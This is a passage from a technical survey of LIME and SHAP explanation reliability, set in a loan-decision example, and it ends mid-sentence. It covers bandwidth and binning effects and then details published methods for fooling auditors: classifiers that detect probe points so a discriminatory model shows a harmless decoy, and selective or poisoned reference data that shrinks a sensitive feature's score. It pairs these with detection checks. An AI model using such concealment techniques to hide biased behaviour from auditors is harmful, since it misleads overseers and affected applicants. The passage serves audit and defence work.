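Someone reading the list wants to know whether the feature mattered, and the zero suggests that it did not. Garreau and von Luxburg therefore regard the cancellation as a defect, and they had already advised readers of the first experiment not to give much weight to the size of the coefficients. The zero could still be defended as correct, because LIME's coefficient compares one range of values with the rest, and being in the middle range leaves the average output of a linear model unchanged.

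### Crossing a bin edge

In the example with four bins, one bin edge is at 0. If the input value moves from 0.01 to −0.01, it leaves the bin from 0 to 5 and enters the bin from −5 to 0, and the coefficient jumps from 3.33 times the slope to −3.33 times the slope. With a slope of 10, the coefficient goes from 33 to −33, while the model's output changes by only 0.2.

The jump is so large because LIME recodes every probe point relative to the input's bin. The column for this feature has a one for each point between 0 and 5 before the move, and for each point between −5 and 0 afterwards. About a quarter of the entries change from one to zero and another quarter from zero to one. The weights also change, since they depend on how many of a point's bins match the input's, and the regression then estimates a different comparison.

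As long as an input stays in the same bin for every feature, its explanation changes only because of sampling noise. Garreau and von Luxburg confirmed this with a model of wine data. They drew new inputs from the same set of bins as the original and could not distinguish the new explanations from the original's. A test with small input changes will therefore make LIME look stable for some inputs and very unstable for others, depending on how close they are to the edge of a bin.

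An input with many features is often close to a bin edge in at least one of them. Four bins give each feature three edges, and 6% of values lie within one percentile of an edge. With 20 independent features, about 71% of inputs have at least one value that close. Using more bins makes each range narrower and the explanation more specific, but it also adds edges. Switching the binning off removes the jumps and turns the coefficients into ordinary slopes.

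### Too wide and too narrow

For non-linear models, the bandwidth matters in LIME's software as well. Garreau and von Luxburg varied it for a smooth non-linear model of the wine data and found that one feature's coefficient changed sign. All the coefficients stabilised at large bandwidths.

They settle because every probe point then has a weight close to 1. With p bins, the coefficient approaches

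β = p/(p − 1) × (average output with the feature in the input's bin − average output over all probe points).

This formula does not include the input's other features. Two applicants whose loan durations fall in the same bin therefore get the same score for loan duration, even if it affects the model's prediction for only one of them.

*Regional Explanations* (Amoukou and Brunel, 2026) uses a model whose output is a₁x₁ + a₂x₂ when x₆ is at most zero, and a₃x₃ + a₄x₄ otherwise. For an input with a clearly negative x₆, small changes to x₃ have no effect. Suppose there are six features, the median of x₆ is zero, and the bandwidth is √(0.75 × 6), or 2.12. Garreau and von Luxburg's formulas for LIME then give x₃ about 49% of the coefficient it would have in a model that always used it. Narrowing the bandwidth to 0.5 reduces this to 19%, but 5,000 probe points then have a total weight of only about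 9. With 20 features, the total would be about 0.000004. Replacing LIME with SHAP does not solve the problem, because Amoukou and Brunel prove that exact Shapley values also credit x₃. These values include the effect of x₃ in cases where x₆ is treated as missing and replaced by a positive value from the reference data.

The width matters most for inputs near a change in the model's behaviour. *Locally Invariant Explanations* (2022) illustrates this with a function of two variables in which one class forms a strip between two regions of the other. Well inside a region, LIME's attributions were about the same for widths of 1 and 2, but near the boundary they differed significantly. In lending, the width would most affect the explanations given to applicants close to the cut-off, for whom a small correction could also change the decision.

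An overly narrow bandwidth causes a different problem, because it can reduce the surrogate to a constant. Gaudel, Galárraga and colleagues (2022) used LIME to explain a random forest's prediction for one wine at three bandwidths, with binning switched off. At 0.1, every coefficient was zero because nearly all the weight was on the explained wine itself, and the best fit to what is effectively a single point is a constant. At 0.75 LIME produced a ranking, and at 100 it produced a different one.

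LIME's default ridge penalty contributes to the collapse. With 20 features, four bins and a bandwidth of 0.75, 5,000 probe points have an average total weight of about 0.04, compared with a penalty constant of 1. The penalty shrinks the coefficients to roughly 1% of their unpenalised size. Tiny scores may therefore reflect the penalty, and scaling up the bar chart would hide the problem.

A small error is no protection against an empty explanation. Shrestha, Dubey and Liu (2025), in *Beyond Linear Surrogates*, measured the typical difference between the surrogate's predicted probabilities and the model's. For a simple classifier of wines, LIME's error rose from 0.009 at a width of 0.1 to 0.848 at a width of 4. This seems to favour the narrowest setting, but in a tiny neighbourhood the model's output hardly changes, so even a constant has a small error. A better measure is

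R² = 1 − (squared error of the surrogate) / (squared error of the best constant),

with both errors weighted. It is 1 for a perfect fit and 0 for a surrogate no better than a constant. For the two wines that Gaudel and colleagues plotted, LIME's R² never exceeded about 0.6 at any bandwidth.

### Which bandwidth is the default?

Published descriptions of LIME's default setting for tabular data disagree. The table shows what each description would imply for 20 features with four bins per feature, where a typical probe point differs from the input in 15 features.

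| Source | Stated default for d features | Value for d = 20 | Weight of a typical probe point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Garreau and von Luxburg, first paper | 0.75d | 15 | 0.97 |
| Garreau and von Luxburg, second paper | √(0.75d) | 3.87 | 0.61 |
| Shrestha and colleagues | 0.75√d | 3.35 | 0.51 |
| Gaudel and colleagues | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.000002 |

The middle two widths are practically equivalent, but the first makes the explanation almost global and the last leaves almost no usable points. Gaudel and colleagues write the weight without the factor of 2 in the exponent, so the same number gives a different width in their formula. Users should check both the value and the formula in the code of the version they run.

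The effect of a bandwidth also depends on how widely the probe points are spread. *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data* (2026) runs LIME in a different software library, Captum, with 200 normally distributed probe points and a bandwidth of 0.1 "to preserve locality". At that bandwidth, with ten features and a spread of 0.1 per feature, the typical weight under the formula exp(−distance²/2ν²) is e⁻⁵, or about 0.007. With a spread of 1, it is e⁻⁵⁰⁰, which is effectively zero.

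### How to run the sweep

*BayLIME* (2020) describes the usual practice as trying several kernel settings and checking whether the explanations make sense. This invites users to keep the explanation they expected. It is better to fix the settings in advance and report all the results:

1. Write down the settings in force: the bandwidth, the weight formula, the number of bins, the penalty and the spread of the probe points.
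2. Choose a range of bandwidths, for example a quarter, a half, one, two and four times the default. LIME draws its probe points without regard to the bandwidth, so a single batch of model outputs is enough for all five, and only the regression has to run again.
3. Repeat this with three, four, five and eight bins, and once without bins. Include odd numbers, because they create a middle bin where coefficients can cancel.
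4. Use several seeds for each setting, as in the test for sampling noise.
5. Record R², the effective sample size and the total weight. Also record the difference between the surrogate's prediction at the input and the model's.
6. Plot each coefficient against the bandwidth, with a band of two standard deviations and with R² on the same horizontal axis. Make one plot for each number of bins.
7. Find the features whose values are close to a bin edge. If rounding or measurement error could move a value across, explain the input again with the value on the other side.

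Unlike KernelSHAP, LIME does not force the difference in step 5, between the surrogate's and the model's predictions at the input, to zero. When Garreau and von Luxburg repeated their two-feature experiment 100 times, LIME's surrogate missed the model's prediction at the input by a similar amount each time. Their theory predicts this error, which remains even with unlimited samples.

The plots are useful at intermediate bandwidths, where enough points count and the weights still favour some points over others. At narrower bandwidths, where the effective sample size is tiny or the penalty exceeds the total weight, zeros give no information about the model. At the wide end, flat curves are not evidence of reliability, because the curves level off for any model once all the weights approach 1.

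Within that range, an explanation is unfit for use if a leading feature changes sign or drops out of the list and sampling noise can't explain the change, or if the reported order appears only at the default setting. It is also unfit if R² is low throughout the range, even if the ranking never changes, because no bandwidth then gives an adequate linear description. There is no agreed threshold for R², but at 0.6 the surrogate leaves 40% of the variation in the model's outputs unexplained, and a report should include that figure.

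When the number of bins varies, only the signs and ranks of the coefficients are worth comparing, because each coefficient measures the input's bin against the others and its size therefore changes with the bins. If a sign changes too, both results may be correct for their own comparison. The lender could then no longer simply state in a refusal notice that a feature counted against the applicant, because that would depend on which ranges of values it had compared.

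### Proposals for choosing the neighbourhood

Researchers disagree about whether wide or narrow bandwidths are safer. Garreau and von Luxburg recommend large bandwidths, which avoid the collapse and most of the sign changes, and they consider the default satisfactory. Shrestha and colleagues argue that the default is too wide to count as local. In a simulation in *Conditional Local Importance by Quantile Expectations* (2024), where the features' influence depended on a known condition, smaller bandwidths recovered that structure more clearly. These positions are compatible, because a wide bandwidth gives a steadier explanation but describes the model's behaviour over a larger region. That may be the wrong explanation for someone who wants the reasons behind one decision. *Green LIME* (2025) points out that a sharply curved model needs a small bandwidth, but that users rarely know how the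 model curves.

Visani, Bagli and Chesani's *OptiLIME* (2020) treats the choice of kernel width as a trade-off between fit and stability. As the width grows, R² tends to fall, because a straight line fits a larger region less well. Stability across runs tends to rise, because the points that carry weight are more spread out and determine the slope more precisely. OptiLIME searches for a width that balances the two. This helps avoid the extremes, but a wide kernel improves stability for any model, so the search should also require a minimum R². R² does not always fall steadily as the width grows, and in Gaudel and colleagues' experiment it collapsed at the smallest widths.

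Gaudel and colleagues attribute that collapse to the order of LIME's steps, because LIME samples points first and then gives the distant ones less weight. Their alternative, Smoothed LIME, is unrelated to Zhou and colleagues' method, although both are abbreviated S-LIME. It samples points at the chosen scale and weights them equally. For tabular data, it adds normal noise with standard deviation σ to the input. For images, it fades patches partly towards black, whereas LIME replaces them entirely. As σ shrinks, the model becomes closer to linear over the sampled region, and the coefficients approach the gradient instead of dropping to zero as LIME's would.

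The tests used models whose important features were known. For a logistic regression on Compas, a dataset about reoffending, Smoothed LIME found all the important features, and LIME found 52% of them on average. On a diabetes dataset, Smoothed LIME found 100% and LIME found 88%. For decision trees the two methods were about equal, at 95% and 94% on the diabetes data and 66% and 65% on Compas. A tree's output is constant between its thresholds, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere, and a small σ again produces an empty explanation. Random forests have the same problem, and both kinds of model are common for tabular data.

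Smoothed LIME also had a higher R² on most of the smooth models, for example 0.79 against 0.31 for a neural network on Compas. This is weaker evidence, because each method used its own best bandwidth and its own neighbourhood, and a smaller neighbourhood is usually easier to fit. R² and the share of important features found peaked at about the same bandwidth, which supports using R² to choose a bandwidth when the important features are unknown. The best bandwidth also varied between inputs. It was 0.0001, 0.003 and 0.02 for three inputs to one deep network, so no single default suits all three. Gaudel and colleagues left the effect on stability for future work.

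Shrestha and colleagues combine local sampling with a more flexible surrogate, made of straight segments whose slope can change at chosen points. On average, its error was 65% lower than LIME's. LEMON, an earlier method that samples locally but keeps a linear surrogate, had already reduced the error by 47%, so much of the improvement comes from the sampling. The changes in slope make the surrogate harder to read as a ranked list of features. The experiments measured only the surrogate's accuracy, so they do not show whether that list becomes more stable.

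*ABLE* (Khadka, Lei and colleagues, 2025) chooses probe points based on where the model's decision changes. It scatters 150 points close to the input and moves each one just far enough to change the predicted class. It then moves the result back until the original class returns. This gives 150 pairs, each with one point on either side of the decision boundary, and ABLE fits a logistic regression to these points.

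Khadka and colleagues compared four variants of ABLE with LIME on 18 neural networks, three for each of six datasets. The variants' average R² was between 0.83 and 0.91, and LIME's was about 0.50. Each method was scored on its own neighbourhood, as in the tests of Smoothed LIME, so the gap is partly due to ABLE having an easier task. With 150 points, ABLE's R² fell only from 0.91 to 0.89 when the radius of the initial scatter rose from 0.2 to 1. The researchers did not report whether the coefficients changed.

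The stability test added a little noise to the input and calculated the Jaccard index of the two top-five lists. The variants averaged 0.90 to 0.93, compared with 0.88 for LIME and 0.90 for GLIME, a version of LIME that builds the weights into the sampling. Some individual results differed much more than the averages. On a neural network that classifies forest cover, LIME scored 0.31 and the best variant 1.00. Three of the variants need the model's gradients. The fourth needs only the model's outputs, which may be all an outside evaluator has, but at 0.901 it was no more stable than GLIME at 0.903.

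ABLE's coefficients describe what separates refusals from approvals at the nearest part of the decision boundary, whereas LIME's describe how the score varies around the application itself. ABLE's may be more relevant to an applicant such as Alice who wants to know what would change the decision. But if the model refused her with high confidence, the nearest boundary can be far from her application, and the points there may not resemble any real applicant.

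## Checking the probe points and the reference data

LIME and KernelSHAP also query the model on inputs that resemble no real applicant. These inputs are off-distribution, meaning unlike the data the model is trained and used on. Training leaves a model's outputs largely unconstrained where there is no training data. If most probe points are off-distribution, an explanation can be stable across seeds and settings and still describe outputs that no applicant will ever receive.

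### How implausible inputs arise

LIME draws each feature of a table separately, so a probe point can combine values that are each ordinary but rarely occur together. In loan data, large amounts usually go with long durations, yet a probe point may pair a very large loan with a repayment period of a few months. The probe points follow the product p(x₁) · p(x₂) · … · p(x_d), which equals the joint distribution of real cases, p(x₁, …, x_d), only if the features are independent.

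Suppose two features are normally distributed with a correlation of 0.9. The ellipse that contains 99% of real cases then contains only about 65% of probe points whose features are drawn independently. With five such pairs, unrelated to one another, 89% of probe points have at least one pair outside its ellipse, compared with 5% of real cases. LIME's distance weights do not correct this, because they depend on distance from the explained input, not from the data. A narrower bandwidth favours more plausible points but again leaves too few usable ones.

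KernelSHAP's probe points are hybrids of two real people. A hybrid may combine Alice's loan amount with another applicant's loan duration, giving a monthly instalment that no lender would agree to. If the data have a separate yes-or-no column for each type of housing and the explainer switches these columns individually, a hybrid can be both an owner and a tenant. Hybrids that differ from a real record in only one or two fields are usually more believable.

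In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020) plotted real records and LIME-style probe points for Compas, a dataset covering 6,172 defendants in Broward County, Florida. They made the probe points by adding random noise to real records, then reduced both sets to two dimensions with principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which data vary most. The probe points were distributed very differently from the real records, even though the plot leaves out most of the detail that could tell them apart.

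### The effect on a coefficient

LIME's coefficients depend linearly on the model's outputs for the probe points. Suppose that a share q of the probe points, chosen at random, receives outputs from the rule that the model follows in use, and that the rest receive outputs from some other rule. On average, the coefficients are then

β = q · β_use + (1 − q) · β_off,

where β_use and β_off are the coefficients that LIME would find if all the probe points followed one rule or the other. If the coefficient for race is −0.42 under the deployed rule and 0 under the other, and a random tenth of the probe points meets the deployed rule, LIME reports 0.1 × (−0.42) + 0.9 × 0 = −0.042. If the realistic points lie closer to the explained input than the others, they carry more weight, and q is roughly their share of the total weight.

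A neural network trained on ordinary loans still returns a number for a huge loan repaid over three months, and two networks with the same accuracy on real applicants may return quite different numbers for it. Even when nobody designed the model to deceive, β_off is therefore more or less arbitrary rather than zero, and it can make a coefficient too large, too small or of the wrong sign.

### A model with different behaviour on probe points

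To see how misleading an explanation could become, Slack and colleagues built models of the form

e(x) = f(x) if x comes from the distribution of real data, and ψ(x) otherwise.

Here f is a discriminatory rule, ψ is a harmless one, and a separate classifier, the detector, decides which applies. For Compas, f predicted a high risk of reoffending for every African-American defendant and a low risk for everyone else, while ψ used only a decoy, an invented feature unrelated to race. The setup was the same for Communities and Crime, a dataset on violent crime in 1,994 American communities, where f used the racial composition of the population. For German Credit, f used gender, and the decoy was an existing feature, the loan rate as a percentage of income.

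The table gives the results with one decoy for records that were not used to build the models. Agreement is the share of these records on which e and f made the same prediction.

| Dataset | Top feature moved to the decoy, LIME | Top feature moved to the decoy, SHAP | Agreement, LIME version | Agreement, SHAP version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compas | 100% | 84% | 100% | 91% |
| Communities and Crime | 100% | 100% | 100% | 75% |
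| German Credit | 91% | 85% | 100% | 80% |

For one defendant, LIME's coefficient for race went from −0.42 to 0.0 and the decoy's went from 0.0 to 0.42, so almost none of the weight can have been on probe points that the deployed rule handled. *Feature Attributions and Counterfactual Explanations Can Be Manipulated* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2021), a later workshop paper, reports that race again lost its place as LIME's top feature in 100% of Compas cases, with one decoy and with two.

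The LIME versions met the prediction-stability constraint, which requires the model's output to stay the same while the attribution changes. The SHAP versions met it only partly. For a quarter of the communities, the combined model's prediction differed from the discriminatory rule's because the detector had mistaken real records for probe points. The model did use the decoy on those records, so an explanation that ranks the decoy first is correct. The SHAP figures therefore overstate how often the explanation was wrong about the model in use.

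In *Unfooling Perturbation-Based Post Hoc Explainers*, Carmichael and Scheirer (2022) repeated the experiment with 20 typical cases as SHAP's reference data, instead of the 10 that Slack and colleagues used. Agreement for the SHAP versions was higher, at 83% to 99%. Averaged over the two kinds of input, their detectors were 99% accurate at separating real records from LIME's probe points, but only 71% to 85% accurate for SHAP's. This fits the observation that SHAP's hybrids are often close to real records.

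SHAP was also harder to mislead when ψ used two decoys and predicted high risk if exactly one of them had the value 1. Race then lost first place in only 67% of Compas cases, and the racial feature lost it in 71% of cases for Communities and Crime. Slack and colleagues attribute this to SHAP's requirement that scores add up to a fixed total, which spreads them over several features when no single feature determines the output.

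### How accurate the detector has to be

The manipulation works only if the detector can recognise probe points. Slack and colleagues varied the detector's quality on Compas and measured it with the F1 score, which is 1 only if the detector catches every probe point and never mistakes a real record for one. The manipulation had little effect on LIME's explanations below a score of about 0.8, but they were very vulnerable above it. SHAP's explanations changed gradually from about 0.45, and only a very accurate detector hid race completely.

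The formula for β suggests one reason for LIME's sudden failure. When a share q of the probe points is handled by the deployed rule, the coefficient for race has size 0.42q and the decoy's has size 0.42(1 − q). At q = 0.6, race leads by 0.25 to 0.17. At q = 0.4, the decoy leads by the same margin. As q falls, the coefficient for race shrinks steadily, but the ranking changes only when q drops below one half. An evaluator who records only the order of the features misses the earlier decline.

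Varying the explainers' settings would not have exposed the manipulation. It worked equally well when Slack and colleagues changed LIME's bandwidth from 0.15√d to 0.95√d, where d is the number of features, and when they used a different distance measure. For SHAP, summarising the reference data by 5 or 15 typical cases instead of 10 made no difference, and a reference of all zeros made the manipulation more effective. Running a second explainer is more useful. Models built to mislead LIME did not mislead SHAP, although models built to mislead SHAP sometimes misled LIME. Disagreement between the two is only a reason to investigate further, because they also disagree about models that were not built to mislead.

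These experiments show that the manipulation is possible, but they don't measure how often it happens. A rule that depends on race alone is far cruder than a realistic biased model, in which race would act together with many correlated features. The decoys for two of the datasets were also invented for the experiments, which made the manipulation easier.

### Checking and filtering the probe points

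An evaluator can check directly whether the probe points are plausible by saving them with their weights and outputs. Some will break hard rules, such as a negative loan duration or two types of housing at once. The evaluator might count any other point as implausible if, for example, it is farther from the nearest real record than 95% of real records are from their nearest real neighbours.

The share of the total weight on plausible points then estimates q. The evaluator can refit the surrogate to these points alone, without new queries, to see how much the coefficients depend on the implausible points. In the invented example, the refit would move the coefficient for race from −0.042 back to about −0.42. If few plausible points remain, the evaluator has to draw more.

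The check may count even realistic variations of an application as implausible when the applicant belongs to a small group, because the reference data contain few similar records. Distances also become less informative when there are many features, a problem that affects LIME's weights too.

Carmichael and Scheirer look for probe points on which the model's output is anomalous, given its outputs for similar real records. For each probe point they find the 15 nearest real records and ask the model for their predicted classes. Let d_same be the largest distance to a neighbour with the same predicted class as the probe point, and d_other the largest distance to a neighbour with a different one. The score is

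d_other / (d_other + d_same).

If no neighbour has the same class as the probe point, d_same is set to infinity and the score is 0. If all neighbours do, d_other is set to infinity and the score is 1. A low score means the model classifies the probe point differently from the real cases around it.

One test for manipulation of a whole model compares the scores of the probe points with those of real records. It measures the difference between the areas under the two cumulative distributions of scores. This difference is large when low scores are more common among the probe points than among the real records.

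| | Without manipulation | With manipulation |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.07 to 0.11 | 0.12 to 0.30 |
| SHAP | −0.05 to 0.00 | 0.12 to 0.25 |

A threshold between 0.11 and 0.12 separates all the LIME cases correctly, but that 0.01 margin is no larger than the variation between repeated trials, which was 0.01 to 0.02. SHAP's margin is much wider. An auditor of an unfamiliar model would also have to set the threshold without examples of that model in both conditions.

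Carmichael and Scheirer use the same score to repair explanations. They discard probe points with low scores and draw replacements until they have enough. They measure the repair by the rank correlation between the explanation and the features the model actually used. For LIME on Compas with two decoys, manipulation had reduced this correlation from 0.31 to 0.10, and filtering restored it to 0.31. For LIME on Communities and Crime with one decoy, filtering only partly repaired the explanation, returning the hidden feature to second place rather than first.

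This defence assumes that the auditor has representative real records, which can be expensive to collect, although a tenth of the Compas records worked nearly as well as the full set. It also assumes that the manipulation is always active. Carmichael and Scheirer did not test manipulation that is active only occasionally, and they warn that an audited company may notice an unusual number of queries. Because the filter removes probe points based on the model's output, it could also remove genuine cases in which a small change in one feature alters the prediction of a model that has not been manipulated. The filter did little harm in their experiments, but the models there followed simple rules.

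### Drawing the probe points closer to the data

An explainer can instead avoid implausible points from the start. Carmichael and Scheirer describe three methods that do this and reduce the effect of the manipulation. Neighborhood SHAP takes its reference data from cases similar to the one being explained. Carmichael and Scheirer consider it unclear how good its explanations are by other measures, and whether the explanations keep SHAP's mathematical properties. CLIME, a version of LIME, restricts the probe points with constraints that an expert has to write by hand, and it works only with discrete data. EMaP moves points in directions chosen to preserve the shape of the dataset.

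A more formal solution is to replace switched-off features with knockoffs, which are artificial copies generated so that swapping any set of features with their copies leaves the joint distribution of originals and copies unchanged. The explainer's probe points then follow the same distribution as the real data. This guarantee requires knowing the features' joint distribution. In practice it has to be estimated, and errors in the estimate can still produce implausible points.

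Knockoffs also become much less useful when features are strongly correlated. For two normally distributed features with correlation ρ of 0.5 or more, both treated the same way, the correlation between a feature and its knockoff must be at least 2ρ − 1. At ρ = 0.9, this is 0.8, and replacing a value with its knockoff typically changes it by only 45% as much as an independent draw would. Switching the feature off this way therefore reveals little about its effect.

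Other versions of SHAP draw the missing values from their distribution given the features that are switched on. In *Fool SHAP with Stealthily Biased Sampling*, Laberge, Aïvodji and colleagues (2022) call these versions "observational" and the usual ones, which break the correlations between features, "interventional". The observational versions keep the probe points plausible but change what the scores mean.

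Take the model f(x) = 2x₁, which ignores x₂. Suppose both features have a mean of 0, a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of 0.9, and that both equal 1 for the explained input. With no feature on, the expected output is 0. With x₁ on, it is 2. With only x₂ on, the best guess for x₁ is 0.9, so the expected output is 1.8. Averaging over the two orders in which the features can be switched on gives

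φ₁ = ½(2 − 0) + ½(2 − 1.8) = 1.1 and φ₂ = ½(1.8 − 0) + ½(2 − 2) = 0.9.

The interventional scores are 2 and 0. Sampling on the distribution moves almost half of the total to x₂, which the model never uses, because x₂ carries information about x₁. If x₁ were race and x₂ a postcode, an auditor would see the influence of race nearly halved; with the roles reversed, the auditor would see race given influence in a model that ignores it. The interventional scores are right about this model because its rule is the same everywhere, including at implausible points. They may be badly wrong for a model whose behaviour changes off the distribution, and the auditor then has to choose between that error and the one caused by sampling on the distribution.

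Realistic sampling makes a LIME-style regression less precise. The probe points have the same correlations as the data, so the columns of the regression become nearly collinear. If two columns have a correlation of 0.9, the explainer needs about five times as many probe points to reach the same precision as with uncorrelated columns.

### Multiplying LIME by SHAP

In *SHLIME*, Chauhan, Duguet and colleagues (2025) tried to combine LIME's resistance to weak detectors with SHAP's more gradual failure by multiplying each feature's LIME score by its SHAP score. When they replicated the Compas experiments, LIME's explanations failed sharply once the detector's F1 score exceeded 0.75, while SHAP's failed gradually from about 0.5. SHLIME held up until about 0.75 and then declined more slowly than LIME, so its advantage over LIME is mainly in the range where all these methods are already failing.

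The comparison may also make SHLIME look better than it is. The manipulated models used detectors designed for LIME or for SHAP, and Chauhan and colleagues acknowledge that a fair test would need a detector built for SHLIME. They also did not assess how well SHLIME explains ordinary models. Multiplying the LIME and SHAP scores causes problems there, because two negative scores give a positive product, and a single score of zero makes the product zero. If a manipulation reduces LIME's coefficient for race to 0.0, as it did for the defendant described above, the product is zero whatever the SHAP value is. Chauhan and colleagues justify the multiplication by stating that SHAP values lie between 0 and 1, but they can be negative and have no general upper limit.

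### What SHAP's scores compare

Even if every probe point is plausible, a SHAP score depends on the reference data. A linear model, f(x) = b + w₁x₁ + … + w_d x_d, shows this most clearly. When SHAP switches on feature j, the output changes by wⱼ(xⱼ − zⱼ), where zⱼ is the value in the reference row, and the other features make no difference. Averaging over the reference rows gives

φⱼ = wⱼ × (xⱼ − mean of feature j in the reference data).

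If a feature has a weight of 2, a value of 1 and a reference mean of 0.4, its score is 2 × (1 − 0.4) = 1.2. If the reference mean is 0.9, the score is 2 × (1 − 0.9) = 0.2, even though the model, the input and the prediction are the same. The mean might be 0.4 among all applicants and 0.9 among those the lender approved, and each score is correct as a comparison with that group. An explanation should therefore name the reference group, because readers can't interpret the score without it.

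Chance would not produce such a difference. According to Laberge and colleagues, some of the SHAP library's explainers take 100 random rows when the reference dataset is larger than that. For a yes-or-no feature with a mean of 0.4, the average of 100 rows has a standard error of 0.049, so the score has a standard error of about 0.1. Nearly all random samples give a score between 1.0 and 1.4. A score of 0.2 means someone used a different population or selected the rows non-randomly.

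*SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation* (2025) reports that common choices in coding the data, such as grouping ages into ranges or choosing an encoding for race, can change how important these features appear in SHAP explanations. A developer may make such choices innocently or use them to obscure discrimination.

### Manipulated reference data

In *Fooling Partial Dependence via Data Poisoning*, Baniecki, Kretowicz and Biecek (2021) changed partial dependence plots by altering the data behind them. A partial dependence plot shows the average prediction over a dataset when one feature is set to the same value in every row, so it uses hybrids much like SHAP's. They bent the curve in a chosen direction using either gradients or a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly recombines and slightly changes candidate datasets and keeps the best ones. In *Manipulating SHAP via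 Adversarial Data Perturbations*, Baniecki and Biecek applied data perturbation to SHAP on medical and financial prediction tasks, and also presented the method as a way to check whether an explanation is stable.

Laberge and colleagues tested whether an auditor would notice. In their scenario, a company's model gives one group better outcomes than another, which the company attributes to acceptable features. This can be true, as in their invented example of a job that involves carrying heavy objects, where 73% of men and 11% of women are hired although the decisions depend only on height and muscle mass. To check the claim, the auditor compares people from the disadvantaged group with reference people from the other group and averages the SHAP scores over these pairs. The averaged scores add up to the difference between the groups' average predictions, and a large score for the sensitive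 feature suggests that the model uses it directly.

For privacy reasons, the company gives the auditor the model's outputs for everyone but the full records of only a few hundred people. The auditor uses two tests to check whether the company chose these people at random. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test finds the largest gap between the cumulative distribution of the outputs in the company's sample and that in a random sample drawn by the auditor. The Wald test compares the average output in the company's sample with the average for the whole group:

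(sample average − group average) / (σ / √M),

where σ is the standard deviation of the outputs in the group and M the sample size. The auditor runs both tests on both groups, each at a significance level of 1.25%, so that the overall rate of false alarms stays at or below 5%. In trials with honest samples, it was between 3.8% and 5.0%.

The genetic algorithm did poorly against these tests. It had no constraint to keep the altered data similar to the original, and it recombined values without accounting for correlations between features, so some altered records were far from any real ones. On a dataset of bank customers and on Communities and Crime, the tests soon flagged the manipulation. On Adult Income, a census dataset, they flagged it less often, but the score for gender fell by at most about 15%, even after two and a half hours of computation.

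Laberge and colleagues' method doesn't alter any records; it only selects which ones to hand over. This works because a SHAP score is an average over the reference people, each of whom contributes separately. The invented example below has four reference people.

| Reference person | Model's output | Score for gender against this person |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | −0.4 |
| B | 0.2 | −0.1 |
| C | 0.8 | −0.4 |
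| D | 0.8 | −0.1 |

The average score over all four records is −0.25, but it is −0.10 if the company supplies only B and D. Half the outputs are still 0.2 and half are 0.8, with an average of 0.5, so a test based on the outputs would not detect the selection. The method gives real records unequal selection probabilities to make the sensitive feature's score small, and it penalizes any change in the distribution of the outputs.

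In 46 experiments with samples of 200 people, the median reduction in the sensitive feature's score was about 90% on Compas and on the bank data, and about 50% on Adult Income and on Communities and Crime. The auditor's tests consistently failed to detect the selection. In one case on Adult Income, gender had the most negative score before the selection and ranked sixth after it. Drawing many random samples and keeping the most favourable one reduced the score much less, because the averages of random samples stay close to the true value.

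The method targets only one sensitive feature. In preliminary trials with gender, relationship and marital status together, it reduced two of the scores considerably, but the third stayed about the same or became slightly more negative. The method also applies only to the interventional version of SHAP.

### Checks on the reference data

Anyone who has a complete SHAP explanation can recover the average prediction on its reference data by subtracting the sum of the scores from the prediction. If the prediction is 0.70 and the scores add up to 0.45, the average was 0.25. Suppose the lender's average prediction over all applicants is 0.31, with a standard deviation of 0.20. If the reference data were 100 randomly chosen applicants, their average would have a standard error of 0.02, so 0.25 is three standard errors below 0.31. Chance would produce a gap that large in about 0.3% of samples, so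 the lender should have to explain how it chose the reference data.

This comparison takes little work and does not require the reference records themselves. It assumes that the auditor has a trustworthy figure for the population's average and that the reference data are supposed to represent the whole population. It can't detect changes that cancel out. Suppose a linear model has two features, each with a weight of 2 and a value of 1 for the explained input, and their reference means are 0.4 and 0.9. Their scores are 1.2 and 0.2. If someone selects reference data with the two means swapped, the scores swap too, but the average prediction stays the same.

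The auditor's two tests also miss small shifts. With 200 people and a standard deviation of 0.3, the Wald test at the 1.25% level detects a shift in the average output only if it is at least about 0.05. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, with 200 people in each sample, detects only gaps of at least about 16 percentage points between the two cumulative distributions. Larger samples make both tests more sensitive, but a selection that preserves the distribution of the outputs passes at any sample size.

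Comparing the inputs as well would catch more cases. In the linear example, it would reveal the selection because the two reference means differ. But even if the averages matched for every feature, the combinations of features might not be representative. In Laberge and colleagues' scenario, the company also refuses to share the full set of inputs.

Letting the auditor choose the reference records is safer. Because the auditor already has a list of everyone's outputs, it can pick entries at random, request the corresponding records, and run the model on them to check that the outputs match. The company could then cheat only by substituting another record with the same output or by falsifying the list from the start. Substitution is easiest when a model has few distinct outputs, as a small decision tree does, because many people then share each output.

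## Stating the worst-case test

An explanation can stay the same across seeds and settings, rest on plausible probe points and a representative reference group, and still change completely when the explained input changes slightly. The worst-case test searches for such a change. Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, stated the task as an optimisation problem for image classifiers:

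maximise D(φ(x), φ(x + δ)) over δ,

subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε and class(x + δ) = class(x).

Here δ is a list of changes, one per feature, and φ(x) and φ(x + δ) are the attributions for the original and changed inputs. D is the divergence, the chosen measure of how much two attributions differ. The budget ε limits ‖δ‖∞, the largest change to any single feature. Ghorbani and colleagues' illustrations use ε = 8, about 3% of the usual pixel scale of 0 to 255. The last condition is the loosest form of the prediction-stability constraint. The model and the explainer's settings stay fixed throughout.

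The budget should be small enough that a reader would treat both inputs as the same case. For an image, nobody should be able to see the difference. In a loan application, a single limit cannot cover both an amount in dollars and a duration in months. It makes more sense to give each feature its own limit, such as its rounding error, and to leave features like the type of housing unchanged. The changed application must also be plausible, for the same reason that a probe point must be.

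*Provable Robust Saliency-based Explanations* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2022) limits the Euclidean length ‖δ‖₂ instead of the largest single change. With many features, the same numerical limit means something very different under the two measures. Changing each of the 150,528 values in a 224 by 224 pixel colour image by ε gives a Euclidean length of 388ε.

### Why the prediction must stay the same

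Explanations of different decisions need not agree. Ghorbani and colleagues explain the predicted class's score before the softmax, the step that turns scores into probabilities, so if the predicted class changes, the function being explained changes too.

Even if the class stays the same, a change in the score can force the explanation to change. Singh, Kumari and colleagues (2019), in *Attributional Robustness Training using Input-Gradient Spatial Alignment*, show this for attributions that add up to the score:

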